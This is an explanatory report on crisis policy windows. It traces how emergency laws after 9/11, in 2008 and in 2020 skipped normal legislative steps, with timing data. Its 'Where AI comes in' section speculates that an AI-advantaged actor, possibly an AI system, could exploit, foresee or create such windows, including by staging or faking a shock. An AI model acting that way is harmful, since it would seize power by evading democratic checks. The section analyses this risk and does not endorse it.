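# Crisis policy windows: how emergencies compress political decisions into days, and whether an AI advantage could exploit them

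## What is a crisis policy window?

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, in January 2012. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it more than four years later, in April 2016. By contrast, the White House sent the United States Senate a draft authorisation for military force on 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks, and Congress passed a narrower version two days later, as Vermeule recounts in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008).

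A crisis policy window is a short period after a shock in which a government can adopt measures that would normally take months or years to pass, or would fail. Some of these measures would have passed later anyway. Others had no majority before the shock and would not have one a year after it, so they can only become law during the window.

Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, reviewed definitions of "crisis" and found the same three elements in them: a threat to something basic, pressure to decide quickly, and uncertainty about the causes and the best response. They also point out that calling something a crisis is a political act. People who want action have a reason to use the word, while people who want to keep a matter off the agenda have a reason to resist it. Whether a policy window opens therefore depends partly on the harm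 and partly on who wins that argument.

### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some matters and leave others alone. He pictured politics as three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions people want the government to deal with. The policy stream contains proposals, which officials, academics and lobbyists draft and revise, often for years. The politics stream contains the public mood, the balance between parties and the pressure from interest groups. A window opens when a recognised problem, an available proposal and political willingness meet. Kingdon called this joining "coupling".

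This differs from the textbook picture, in which officials notice a problem, look for solutions and then choose one. In Kingdon's account, each stream runs largely independently, and a proposal may be much older than the problem it ends up solving. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch, so whoever hopes to use a window may need a solution ready before it opens. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone exploits them.

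Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who do the coupling. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change. They can be ministers, civil servants, campaigners or professors.

The original model dealt mainly with how proposals reach the agenda, rather than how they become law. Signé (2026) traces how later scholars tried to extend it to adoption in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a report for the Brookings Institution. Herweg and colleagues (2015) distinguished an "agenda window," in which a problem meets a proposal, from a "decision window," in which vetoes, party discipline and vote counts determine whether the proposal passes. In ordinary times the two can be years apart, but after the attacks of 2001 both fell within one week.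 The term "crisis policy window" therefore covers both the attention a measure receives and its adoption.

The streams are a metaphor, and critics complain that researchers apply it loosely and define its terms in different ways. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard summaries of his framework, but only 334 met their test for actually applying it. So the model's popularity is weak evidence that it is right. It is still useful as a checklist because, when a crisis produces no law, one can ask whether the problem, the proposal or the willingness was missing.

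### Focusing events

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for the push that moves a problem up the agenda. He used it broadly, for a disaster, a symbol that caught on, or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the idea to something researchers could measure. It defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. The event does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

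That last condition explains much of the political force of such events. Specialists usually learn about a slow problem, such as a rising disease rate, before others do, and have time to settle on an interpretation. After an explosion or an attack, nobody has that head start, and officials have to respond in public while they are still finding out what happened.

The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in 1989 shows how this works. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil pollution. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this case with school shootings in the United States, which repeatedly take over the political agenda but do not often lead to new policy.

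Birkland's definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell at the time how much an event will change. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his theory and Kingdon's "entirely retrodictive", meaning that they identify a focusing event by its effects. He adds that such events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves.

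The COVID-19 pandemic fits the definition of a focusing event badly, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts and it struck no single place. It still drew attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of several infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of congressional debates from 1995 to 2020, and estimated that the pandemic had a profound effect on both. Another article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, calls it a prime example of a focusing event. The disagreement is mostly about the label. Legislatures passed very large measures within weeks in 2020, so a crisis policy window can open without a focusing event in the strict sense. A focusing event can also occur without opening a window, as the school shootings show.

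### How long ordinary legislation takes

Judging whether a crisis decision was fast requires a baseline. Most European Union laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must agree on a text. Between 2019 and 2024, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The 17-month figure is more typical, since *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) puts the share of proposals adopted at first reading in that term at 86 per cent.

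It is harder to give a single figure for the United States. A bill may go through committees, votes in both chambers and the president's decision, but the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) says that the path is rarely predictable and that many bills do not follow the usual sequence. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance reform that President Obama signed in March 2010, took 187 days from introduction to signature. *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (Hughes and Carlson, 2015) uses it as an example of a slow law, even though one party held the presidency and both chambers when it passed. The paper analyzes more than 2,200 important bills from 1949 to 2010 and finds that they took about 60 days longer on average when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. The delay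 appeared only when the parties were at least moderately far apart ideologically.

Both sets of figures understate the contrast with a crisis. They measure time from a text's formal introduction, but the argument over health reform had begun long before that. The averages also leave out every proposal that failed. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017, later updated), members introduced 16,601 bills and resolutions in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and 2 per cent became law. In ordinary times, then, most proposals are never adopted, rather than adopted slowly.

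Birkland describes policymaking as usually slow and deliberate, "often by design". Some of this slowness is wasteful, but some is protective, because delay gives opponents time to read a text, find its drawbacks and organise against it. After a focusing event, supporters of a change therefore try to attach it to the event while alarm is high, and opponents try to slow the process until people start to weigh the change's drawbacks.

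### Two fast routes

A government in a crisis can act quickly under a new law or an existing one. An emergency statute is a law passed quickly in response to a crisis, such as the September 2001 authorisation of military force. A standing emergency power is an existing legal power that an executive can activate by declaring an emergency. For example, under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president who declares a national emergency can use special powers that Congress placed in many other statutes.

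An emergency statute can do almost anything the constitution allows, including things nobody had thought of a month earlier, but it needs a majority, and each legislator whose vote is needed can ask for something in return. A standing emergency power needs no new vote, so it can take effect within hours, but only within the limits an earlier legislature set. Its use depends mainly on whether the situation really is an emergency, which the executive usually decides for itself at first. A shock helps a new statute pass by changing what legislators will accept, whereas it gives the executive a justification for using a standing power that already exists.

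Both routes usually involve delegation, a legislature's grant of decision-making power to the executive. In the 2001 force authorisation, for example, Congress allowed the president to use force against the nations, organisations or persons he determined had planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did, without naming any of them. Delegation is attractive in a crisis because legislators who do not yet know the facts can leave the details to someone who will learn them sooner. But the most important choices may then come after the vote, when fewer people are watching.

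One common answer is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The USA PATRIOT Act widened American police and surveillance powers about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and many of its more controversial provisions were set to expire on 31 December 2005. A sunset clause makes the legislature decide again after the alarm has faded, though it can still make the same decision.

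### Where AI comes in

An AI-advantaged actor is a government, faction, company or AI system with access to much more capable AI than those who would check its power. The advantage is relative, so a president's office with excellent AI has none if the legislature, courts and press have the same tools. Even a modest system could give an actor this advantage if nobody else had anything comparable.

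Suppose the actor's lead is mainly in thinking speed, so it can analyse a situation, draft a bill and anticipate objections in an hour, while its rivals need weeks. In ordinary politics, much of that lead is wasted. If a law takes the European average of 17 months, and we assume for illustration that analysis and drafting account for two of them, an actor that finishes this work in an hour still has to wait 15 months. Hearings, negotiations between parties and votes can only go as fast as the people involved, and opponents can use that time to catch up.

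If a crisis compresses the whole process to ten days, and the other participants need five of those days just to understand the text, the fast actor's head start covers half of the available time. A crisis policy window would remove part of the delay that protects slower participants and make the remaining hours more valuable to whoever can think fastest. This is an inference from how legislatures work, not a measured effect.

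There are good reasons to doubt the size of the AI advantage. A lobbyist who already has a three-year-old draft is also ready on the first day without AI, so thinking speed should matter most when the crisis is so unfamiliar that no existing draft fits. An emergency statute still needs votes, and legislators can reject a text they distrust without understanding it. AI is also not the only source of unequal influence. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé summarises, call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote a problem, offer their own products as the solution and lobby for it, all at the same time. They attribute that influence to money, research funding and control of digital infrastructure, which a company could have without the best AI models.

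An AI-advantaged actor might foresee a window, use one or create one, and evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the others. To foresee a window, the actor must predict that a shock is coming, or predict whether and how a government will act on one that has just happened. Birkland's remark about retrodiction suggests that this is hard even for specialists. To use a window, the actor needs a text, an argument and allies while the window is open, but does not need to have predicted anything. Policy entrepreneurs routinely use windows, and mostly do so lawfully.

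Creating a window means causing a shock, faking one, or persuading people that an existing situation is an emergency. Petridou and colleagues note that entrepreneurs sometimes make their own opportunities, but this can mean just a well-timed campaign, not a staged attack. Birkland reserves the term "focusing event" for something outside the control of the major actors, so none of them can gain an advantage by planning it. A staged shock could have the same political effect only while others believed that nobody in the debate had planned it.

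## How fast did decisions move after 9/11, in 2008 and in 2020?

Measuring how fast a crisis law moved requires the dates of the shock, the first draft's arrival in the legislature, and the signature. The last two are usually clear from official records. The date of the shock is obvious only for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The financial crisis had been building for more than a year, but a reasonable starting point is 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. For the pandemic, a reasonable starting point is 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization first described COVID-19 as a pandemic.

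Six laws on war, surveillance, bank rescue and disease were signed 7 to 45 days after the shocks that prompted them, counting from those dates. The slowest, the USA PATRIOT Act, took 37 days from first draft to signature, about a fifth of the time the Affordable Care Act took from introduction to signature.

### The authorisation of force, September 2001

On Wednesday 12 September, the White House gave congressional leaders its draft authorization for the use of military force. The leaders of both chambers had decided to negotiate the wording themselves instead of sending it through committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). Other members could suggest language only through their party leaders. By Friday the negotiators had removed the broadest part of the White House draft.

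On Friday 14 September, senators met in their party groups from 9.15 to 10.15 a.m. to discuss the final text. The Senate passed it before 11 a.m., by 98 votes to 0. It acted under a unanimous consent agreement, which any single senator can block. The agreement also ruled out further votes until after the following Wednesday.

This put pressure on the House of Representatives, because any amendment would have delayed further action by at least five days. After several hours of debate, the House passed the Senate's text late that evening by 420 to 1, with Barbara Lee of California voting against. It had first rejected a motion by John Tierney of Massachusetts that would have required the president to report on his actions every 60 days. Nobody can tell from the result how many members opposed Tierney's idea and how many opposed only the delay it would have caused.

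President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 18 September, seven days after the attacks. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–40* (2001) is two pages long in its official printing and grants the power to use force in a single sentence of 60 words. Members could read it in a minute but lacked time to work out where it might lead. Congress had previously authorised force against named countries, or against unnamed countries in a particular region, but never against "organizations or persons", and it did so this time without a hearing or a committee report.

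### The USA PATRIOT Act, September and October 2001

The administration's surveillance proposals moved more slowly. Attorney General John Ashcroft brought them to the Capitol on 19 September, eight days after the attacks. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, handed over his own proposals at the same meeting. Leahy later recounted the whole sequence of events on the Senate floor, in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). He was a negotiator with grievances, so his dates are more reliable than his claims about who was to blame.

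Congress did hold hearings. Ashcroft testified to the House Judiciary Committee on 24 September and to Leahy's committee the next day. He had set aside an hour and a half for the senators and stayed another 15 minutes, but some never got to ask questions. Members sent him written questions instead, and Leahy said a month later that no answers had arrived. Senator Russell Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, held another hearing on 3 October about the effect on civil liberties. Leahy thought he had settled several disputed points with the administration on 30 September, but it withdrew from the agreement over the next two days.

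The House committee stage looked most like ordinary lawmaking. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, and John Conyers, its senior Democrat, announced a compromise on 1 October. Two days later the committee held a markup, where members go through a bill and vote on changes. It lasted until after 8 p.m. and ended in a 36–0 vote, according to Government Technology's *House Panel Approves Expanded Surveillance Powers*. Conyers said he could not remember the committee ever being unanimous before.

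The Senate skipped the markup stage. Its leaders introduced their own bill on 4 October and held it "at the desk", so it went straight to the floor instead of to Leahy's committee. The Senate passed it on 11 October by 96 to 1. The Senate had also bypassed the committee in 1995 with the antiterrorism bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing, but the later stages were slow and that bill took about a year to become law.

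On 12 October the House leadership dropped the bill that the committee had approved unanimously and substituted a new one. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, reported its plan after the House returned from a recess at 11 a.m., according to the Congressional Record. House rules normally require a two-thirds majority to take up such a plan on the day it is reported. The House voted 216 to 205 to waive that requirement, finishing at 12.16 p.m. The plan allowed one hour of debate and no amendments.

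The bill passed that day by 337 to 79, according to a press release from the Rules Committee's chair, *Dreier Praises House Approval of Anti-Terrorism Bill* (2001). Comparing the two votes shows that more than a hundred members opposed the procedure and then supported the bill. Many of them objected to the haste but were unwilling to vote against an antiterrorism law a month after the attacks.

Several opponents said nobody had had time to read the new text. In that day's debate, David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, complained that members would have to "vote blind" (Congressional Record, 2001). Sensenbrenner replied that the text was largely the Senate's bill, which had been public for more than a week, and that staff from both parties had seen the House's changes. Majority staff on his House Judiciary Committee made a similar case in their *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT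 Act* (2001), calling most core provisions very similar or identical to those the committee had approved.

Sensenbrenner was right that the main ideas were familiar, but the debate suggests that members did not know what was in the bill. One gave its length as 140 pages, another as 175 and a third as 187. Carolyn Maloney of New York said that the sunset clause was gone, while Sensenbrenner described a sunset after three years with a possible two-year extension. Mark Kirk of Illinois was also wrong when he said that no provision would last more than five years. Leahy later explained that the sunset in the House bill did not cover at least two of the disputed powers.

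The two chambers had now passed different bills. Normally they would appoint a conference, a temporary joint committee, to reconcile them. The House did not ask for one, and negotiators worked informally for nearly two weeks. Meanwhile, a letter containing anthrax reached the Senate on 15 October, and congressional office buildings closed for testing. Leahy argued that a conference would have produced a final bill a week earlier. He also hoped to use a conference to add provisions to the bill, so his estimate is not neutral. Still, skipping the conference quite possibly saved no time.

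The negotiators produced a third text, H.R. 3162, which merged the two chambers' bills and added money-laundering rules from another House bill (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The House debated it for an hour on the evening of 23 October, according to a copy of the floor log on the mailing list Politech. The leadership used "suspension of the rules", a procedure that bars amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. In a letter to the House that day, the civil liberties group ACLU (2001) objected that representatives would "once again" have to vote on a bill they had not had a chance to read.

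The House passed the Patriot Act the next morning by 357 to 66 (Congressional Record, *Uniting and Strengthening America*, 2001). The printed bill ran to 342 pages. On 25 October the Senate set aside about five hours for debate, divided among eight senators (Congressional Record, 2001). Leahy opened by saying that the Senate would pass the bill that day, so the speeches were not going to change the outcome. The Senate voted 98 to 1 in favour at 1.54 p.m., with Feingold against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 313*). Bush signed the Act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

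### The bank rescue of 2008

In 2008 officials used existing powers for months before they asked for a new law. In March the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion under an emergency power from the 1930s. On the evening of 18 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told congressional leaders that rescuing one firm at a time was no longer enough.

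On Saturday 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a draft of about three pages that would give it authority to buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from financial institutions. Paulson and Bernanke defended it before the Senate Banking Committee on 23 September and the House Financial Services Committee on 24 September. Neither committee held a markup. Congressional leaders negotiated directly with the Treasury, and McEowen recounts in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* that they seemed to have reached a deal over the weekend of 27 and 28 September. By then the draft was about 110 pages long.

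The House Rules Committee met that Sunday to set the terms of debate. By voice vote it rejected a request to allow amendments, then a request to allow just one amendment from the Republican leader. The terms also excluded a motion to recommit, which is usually the minority party's last chance to change a bill. A list of the committee's votes records this under the title *Providing for the consideration of the Senate amendment to H.R. 3997* (2008). The House reconvened at 12.02 a.m. on Monday to receive the committee's report, according to the Congressional Record, and voted on the bill later that day.

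The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. Democrats supported it by 140 to 95, while Republicans opposed it by 133 to 65. Some Republicans blamed a speech that Speaker Nancy Pelosi gave just before the vote, in which she criticised the Bush administration's economic record. The speech might have mattered, since twelve switched votes would have reversed the result, but it does not explain the 95 Democratic votes against the bill.

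The Dow Jones index closed down 777.68 points, or 6.98 per cent, and the broader S&P 500 lost 8.79 per cent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). This was the Dow's largest one-day fall in points up to that time, although it had lost more than a fifth of its value in a single day in October 1987. The vote may not have caused all of the fall, because Wachovia, one of the largest American banks, had agreed to an emergency sale that morning.

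The Senate then passed a new version by 74 to 25 on Wednesday 1 October. It kept the rescue, raised the limit on federal insurance for bank deposits to $250,000, extended business and energy tax breaks, and stopped the alternative minimum tax, a parallel income tax, from rising, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008). The House accepted the Senate's text by 263 to 171 on Friday 3 October. By 3.12 p.m. that day, *House Passes Bailout Bill*, a post by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, reported that Bush had signed it.

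The rescue gained 58 votes in the House between Monday and Friday, when it passed. Share prices fell again that day. The earlier market fall may have won some of those votes, but the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning* also describes four days of heavy lobbying, and Taxpayers for Common Sense put the cost of the Senate's additions at $110 billion. It isn't possible to tell from the vote totals how many members changed their minds because of the market, the lobbying or a tax break.

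The final Act was 451 pages long, up from three in the Treasury's draft two weeks earlier. Some of the added text came from negotiations over how the Treasury could spend the money, but much of it had little to do with banks. The Senate's tax provisions would have been controversial or slow to pass as separate legislation, and they became law because they were in a bill that the leaders of both parties wanted to pass.

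Both House votes on the bank rescue were on bills originally written for other purposes. H.R. 3997, which failed on 29 September, had started as tax relief for soldiers, volunteer firefighters and Peace Corps volunteers, as its title in the Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) shows. H.R. 1424, which passed on 3 October, had been a bill about insurance cover for mental illness, according to the Congressional Record of that day. Congressional leaders reuse older bills because those bills have already gone through some of the required stages. The Senate also needed a House bill to attach its tax changes to, because the constitution requires tax bills to start in the House.

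### Three pandemic laws of March 2020

#### The CARES Act in the United States

Congress passed two smaller laws before the largest one, the CARES Act. President Donald Trump signed $8.3 billion of emergency health spending on 6 March 2020 and a law on paid sick leave and free testing on 18 March. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell introduced the first draft of the CARES Act on 19 March. The 247-page draft offered money to households, small businesses, airlines and other large companies.

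No committee held a hearing on the bill or marked it up. Groups of senators negotiated with each other and with Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin. McConnell tried twice to move to formal debate before there was a deal. That required 60 votes, and the attempts failed by 47 to 47 on 22 March and 49 to 46 on 23 March. Several Republican senators were absent because they had the virus or had been near somebody who did, but their votes would not have been enough to reach 60. Most Democrats were holding out for changes, including more money for hospitals and tighter supervision of loans to companies.

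Negotiators announced an agreement in the early hours of 25 March, and the Senate passed the bill 96 to 0 late that night. The bill was now about 880 pages long, so a senator starting at breakfast would have had to read almost a page a minute to finish before the vote. It cost about $2.2 trillion, more than three times the size of the 2008 rescue. Once again the Senate used an old House bill, H.R. 748, which had originally dealt with a tax on health insurance plans.

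The House passed the CARES Act, then the largest relief package in American history, by voice vote on 27 March. In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the presiding officer judges which side has won, so there is no record of how each representative voted. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked for a recorded vote, but fewer than the required fifth of the members present supported him. He also questioned whether enough members were there to do business. Many had travelled back to Washington that morning because they expected this challenge, and the presiding officer counted enough members to proceed. Trump signed the Act that afternoon.

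#### The Coronavirus Act in the United Kingdom

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill in the House of Commons on Thursday 19 March. The Commons completed all the remaining stages on Monday 23 March, and the House of Lords dealt with the bill on 24 and 25 March. On the 25th it received royal assent, the formal approval that makes a bill law. Parliament then began its Easter break early.

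The Act has 102 sections and 29 schedules and runs to more than 300 pages. Its subjects include the registration of retired doctors and nurses, the detention of people who might be infectious, court hearings by video, and the postponement of local elections. Bills usually spend weeks in the Commons, where a small committee examines most of them line by line and can take evidence from outside experts. For this bill, the whole House sat as the committee for part of one day and heard no witnesses. Members passed it without a recorded vote. The government made one notable concession, a review by the Commons every six months.

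The legal basis for England's lockdown was the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Coronavirus Act. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March, and the health secretary gave it legal force on 26 March with regulations under the 1984 Act. These took effect before Parliament had seen them, and members did not debate them until May. The government therefore imposed the most intrusive measure of the crisis under an existing emergency power, while Parliament spent its limited time on a new statute.

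#### Rule by decree in Hungary

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020. Under the constitution at the time, most decrees issued in a state of danger lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend them. On 20 March the government submitted a bill under which parliament would approve extensions in advance. The bill would let ministers suspend laws or depart from them by decree for as long as the state of danger lasted. It would also create prison sentences for people who obstructed quarantine or spread false information that hampered the response.

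The government wanted parliament to take up the bill almost at once, but waiving the normal timetable needed the support of four-fifths of the members, and on 23 March the opposition refused. Opposition parties said they would accept emergency powers with an end date, which the government did not offer. Parliament passed the bill on 30 March by 137 votes to 53, meeting the required two-thirds majority, and President János Áder signed it the same day.

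Hungary's procedure was in some ways more regular than Britain's. Members had ten days to consider a text of only a few pages, and their votes were recorded. But Viktor Orbán's governing alliance already had a two-thirds majority, so opponents could use the extra time to object but could not change the result. The resulting law was more open-ended than the British one, which had a two-year limit from the start. The time a bill takes to pass is therefore a poor guide to how much power it grants the government.

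### Where the cases differ

The attacks of 2001 happened in one morning, and nobody disputed that they were an emergency. The White House could produce a draft within a day, partly because it left the hardest question, who was responsible, for the president to decide later. In 2008 the problem had been visible for months, but officials believed until September that they could handle it under existing law. Congress also had to judge the technical claim that buying mortgage assets would stop the panic, which few members could check themselves. In 2020 governments knew that infections were rising but not how far they would rise, and each day of delay could make the outbreak worse.

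These differences make the time from shock to first draft hard to compare. The World Health Organization declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, six weeks before it used the word "pandemic". Counting from that date adds 41 days for each of the three pandemic laws. Counting the financial crisis from Bear Stearns adds about six months. The time from first draft to signature does not depend on which starting date is chosen, and it ranges from 6 to 37 days for the six laws.

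The pandemic also affected how legislatures worked. Crowded chambers could spread the virus, so members had a genuine health reason to keep debates short and avoid queuing to vote, which also spared them from taking a recorded position. The anthrax letters had a similar but smaller effect in the autumn of 2001, when they kept staff out of their offices during the final negotiations.

Opposition slowed several of these laws, but only briefly. The House's rejection of the bank rescue delayed it by four days. Senate Democrats held up the CARES Act for about three days after the first failed vote, and Hungary's opposition delayed its law by a week. The delays to the bank rescue and the CARES Act led to changes in their texts. The PATRIOT Act took longest, even though it passed by very large majorities, because negotiators disagreed about its contents and no market was falling during the negotiations.

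In each crisis, officials made some of their quickest decisions under standing emergency powers rather than through new statutes. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend to AIG a day after Lehman failed, and England's lockdown became law within three days of Johnson's announcement.

An actor who could use AI to read bills faster would have gained nothing from it with the 60-word force authorisation. It would have helped a good deal on 12 October 2001, when members disagreed about the length of the bill in front of them, or on 25 March 2020, when senators had less than a day to read 880 pages. But it would have helped only with understanding the bill. A few leaders controlled the wording on both days, so somebody outside their negotiations could have found a flaw or an opportunity in the text but could not have changed it.

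In the table, the first draft is the first legislative text to reach the legislature, and the hearings are the main ones on the proposal itself. Page counts are for the bill as members saw it, except for the force authorisation and the Coronavirus Act, where they are for the printed law. Printed laws use smaller type, so these counts are only a rough guide. The CARES Act, for example, ran to about 880 pages as a bill and 335 as a law.

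| Law | Starting date | Days from shock to first draft | Days from first draft to signature | Size | Main hearings | Final votes | Main steps skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US) | 11 September 2001 | 1 | 6 | 2 pages | None | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 | All committee stages |
| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | 11 September 2001 | 8 | 37 | 342 pages | 24 and 25 September, 3 October | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 | Senate markup, conference, House floor amendments, time to read |
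| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (US) | 15 September 2008 | 5 | 13 | 451 pages, $700 billion | 23 and 24 September | Senate 74–25, House 263–171 (after 205–228) | Markup, House floor amendments |
| CARES Act (US) | 11 March 2020 | 8 | 8 | About 880 pages, $2.2 trillion | None | Senate 96–0, House by voice | Hearings, markup, time to read, recorded House vote |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | 11 March 2020 | 8 | 6 | More than 300 pages | None | No recorded vote on passage | Outside evidence, line-by-line committee, gaps between stages |
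| Coronavirus containment law (Hungary) | 11 March 2020 | 9 | 10 | A few pages | None | 137–53 | Little, after the opposition refused to waive the timetable |

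## Why do some crises speed up political decisions while others do not?

Congress authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks, but many other shocks have led to no law. The usual explanations for speed are that the public rallies behind its leader, that legislators fear blame for doing nothing, that they depend on the executive for facts, that events set a deadline, and that party leaders can shorten the normal procedure. Each helps explain some fast laws, but most were also present in crises that produced no law.

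### The rally effect

The rally effect is a rise in public support for a leader after a national shock. In a Gallup poll that ended the day before the attacks of 11 September 2001, 51 per cent of Americans approved of George W. Bush's job performance. Within a week of that poll, approval had reached 86 per cent, and by 22 September it was 90 per cent, the highest Gallup had recorded for any president.

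In 1970, the political scientist John Mueller described the rally-round-the-flag effect, a rise in public support for the president that he expected after sudden, dramatic international events that directly involve the president. Richard Brody later argued that the effect also depends on opposition politicians, who often hold back criticism while the facts are unclear. News reports then contain little dissent, and the public supports the president too. If Brody is right, this lack of criticism partly explains both the president's poll ratings and the lopsided votes in Congress in September 2001, and the polls did not necessarily cause the votes.

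Other fast laws passed without much of a rally in support for the president. Bush's approval was about 30 per cent in September 2008 and fell as the financial crisis worsened, yet Congress gave his Treasury $700 billion. In March 2020, when the Senate passed the CARES Act unanimously, Donald Trump's approval rose by only five points, from 44 to 49 per cent.

A large rise in a president's approval can also fail to speed up legislation. George H. W. Bush had 89 per cent approval in early March 1991, just after the Gulf War. He asked Congress to pass a transport bill and a crime bill within 100 days, and it passed neither in that time. Americans admired how he had handled the war, but this gave legislators no reason to change their minds about transport or crime.

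### Fear of blame for inaction

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. After an attack, a legislator who opposes a security bill risks blame for the next one, while a legislator who supports a flawed bill shares responsibility with hundreds of colleagues for flaws that may take years to appear. This would explain why more than a hundred House members voted against the rushed procedure for the PATRIOT Act in October 2001 and then voted for the bill on the same day.

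Legislators' motives are hard to measure. They rarely admit that they voted out of fear, and in the record those votes look the same as votes cast out of conviction.

Legislators can also fear blame for acting. House Speaker Mike Johnson appealed to this fear in September 2026, when he said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). Even in a crisis, politicians argue over whether inaction is the riskier choice, and those who want delay sometimes win.

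### Dependence on the executive for information

After an attack, the executive has the intelligence reports, and in a banking panic, the treasury and the central bank have the figures. Legislators cannot easily check what officials tell them and may decide that trusting the officials is safer.

*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2025) explains why legislators are less informed in a financial crisis. Congress holds fewer hearings on crisis laws, so even members of the specialist committee and their staff know less than usual and rely more on party leaders. Legislators would normally also hear from the industry, but after a crash they distrust the banks and their lobbyists. The facts are also unclear. Economists have published explanations of a crisis years after it began, and new data has cast doubt on them a decade later.

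This dependence speeds up decisions only if the executive wants to act. An executive that denies there is an emergency can withhold its information, which leaves legislators with less to work with. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

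### A deadline set by events

In 2008 and 2020, Congress could see the damage from each day of delay. Share prices were falling while it debated the bank rescue, and businesses were closing while it negotiated the CARES Act. It was under no such time pressure with the PATRIOT Act, the slowest of the six laws to pass.

A legislature's calendar also sets deadlines, which can help either a bill's supporters or its opponents. The Senate's pause in voting after 14 September 2001 pushed the House to accept the force authorisation unchanged. In September 2026 the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign, so opponents of an AI law only had to wait.

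### Leaders' control of procedure

Party leaders can skip hearings, limit debate and forbid amendments. Romano compared important American banking laws that followed financial crises with those passed in calmer times. The crisis laws tended to have fewer hearings, and the House more often debated them under rules that restricted amendments. It typically took up the other bills under open rules or by unanimous agreement. A general decline in congressional debate over the decades does not explain the difference.

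The crisis laws also tended to pass in Congresses where the House majority was large and voted together, and they more often passed over the minority's opposition. Democrats controlled every Congress in the study that passed laws after a financial crisis. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a crisis from that of a strong Democratic majority, which might have used restrictive rules anyway. Romano also compared only bills that became law, so we cannot tell from the study whether restrictive rules helped bills pass.

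Leaders can use the same powers to stop a bill. The Speaker can usually keep it off the House floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and the fastest route, unanimous consent, fails if one senator objects.

### Christchurch and Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Barack Obama, who had just won re-election, asked Congress for stricter gun laws. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, wrote a compromise that extended the checks to sales at gun shows and online. On 17 April 2013 the compromise won a majority in the Senate, 54 to 46, but failed because it needed 60 votes. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, supported it but voted no so that he could bring it back later.

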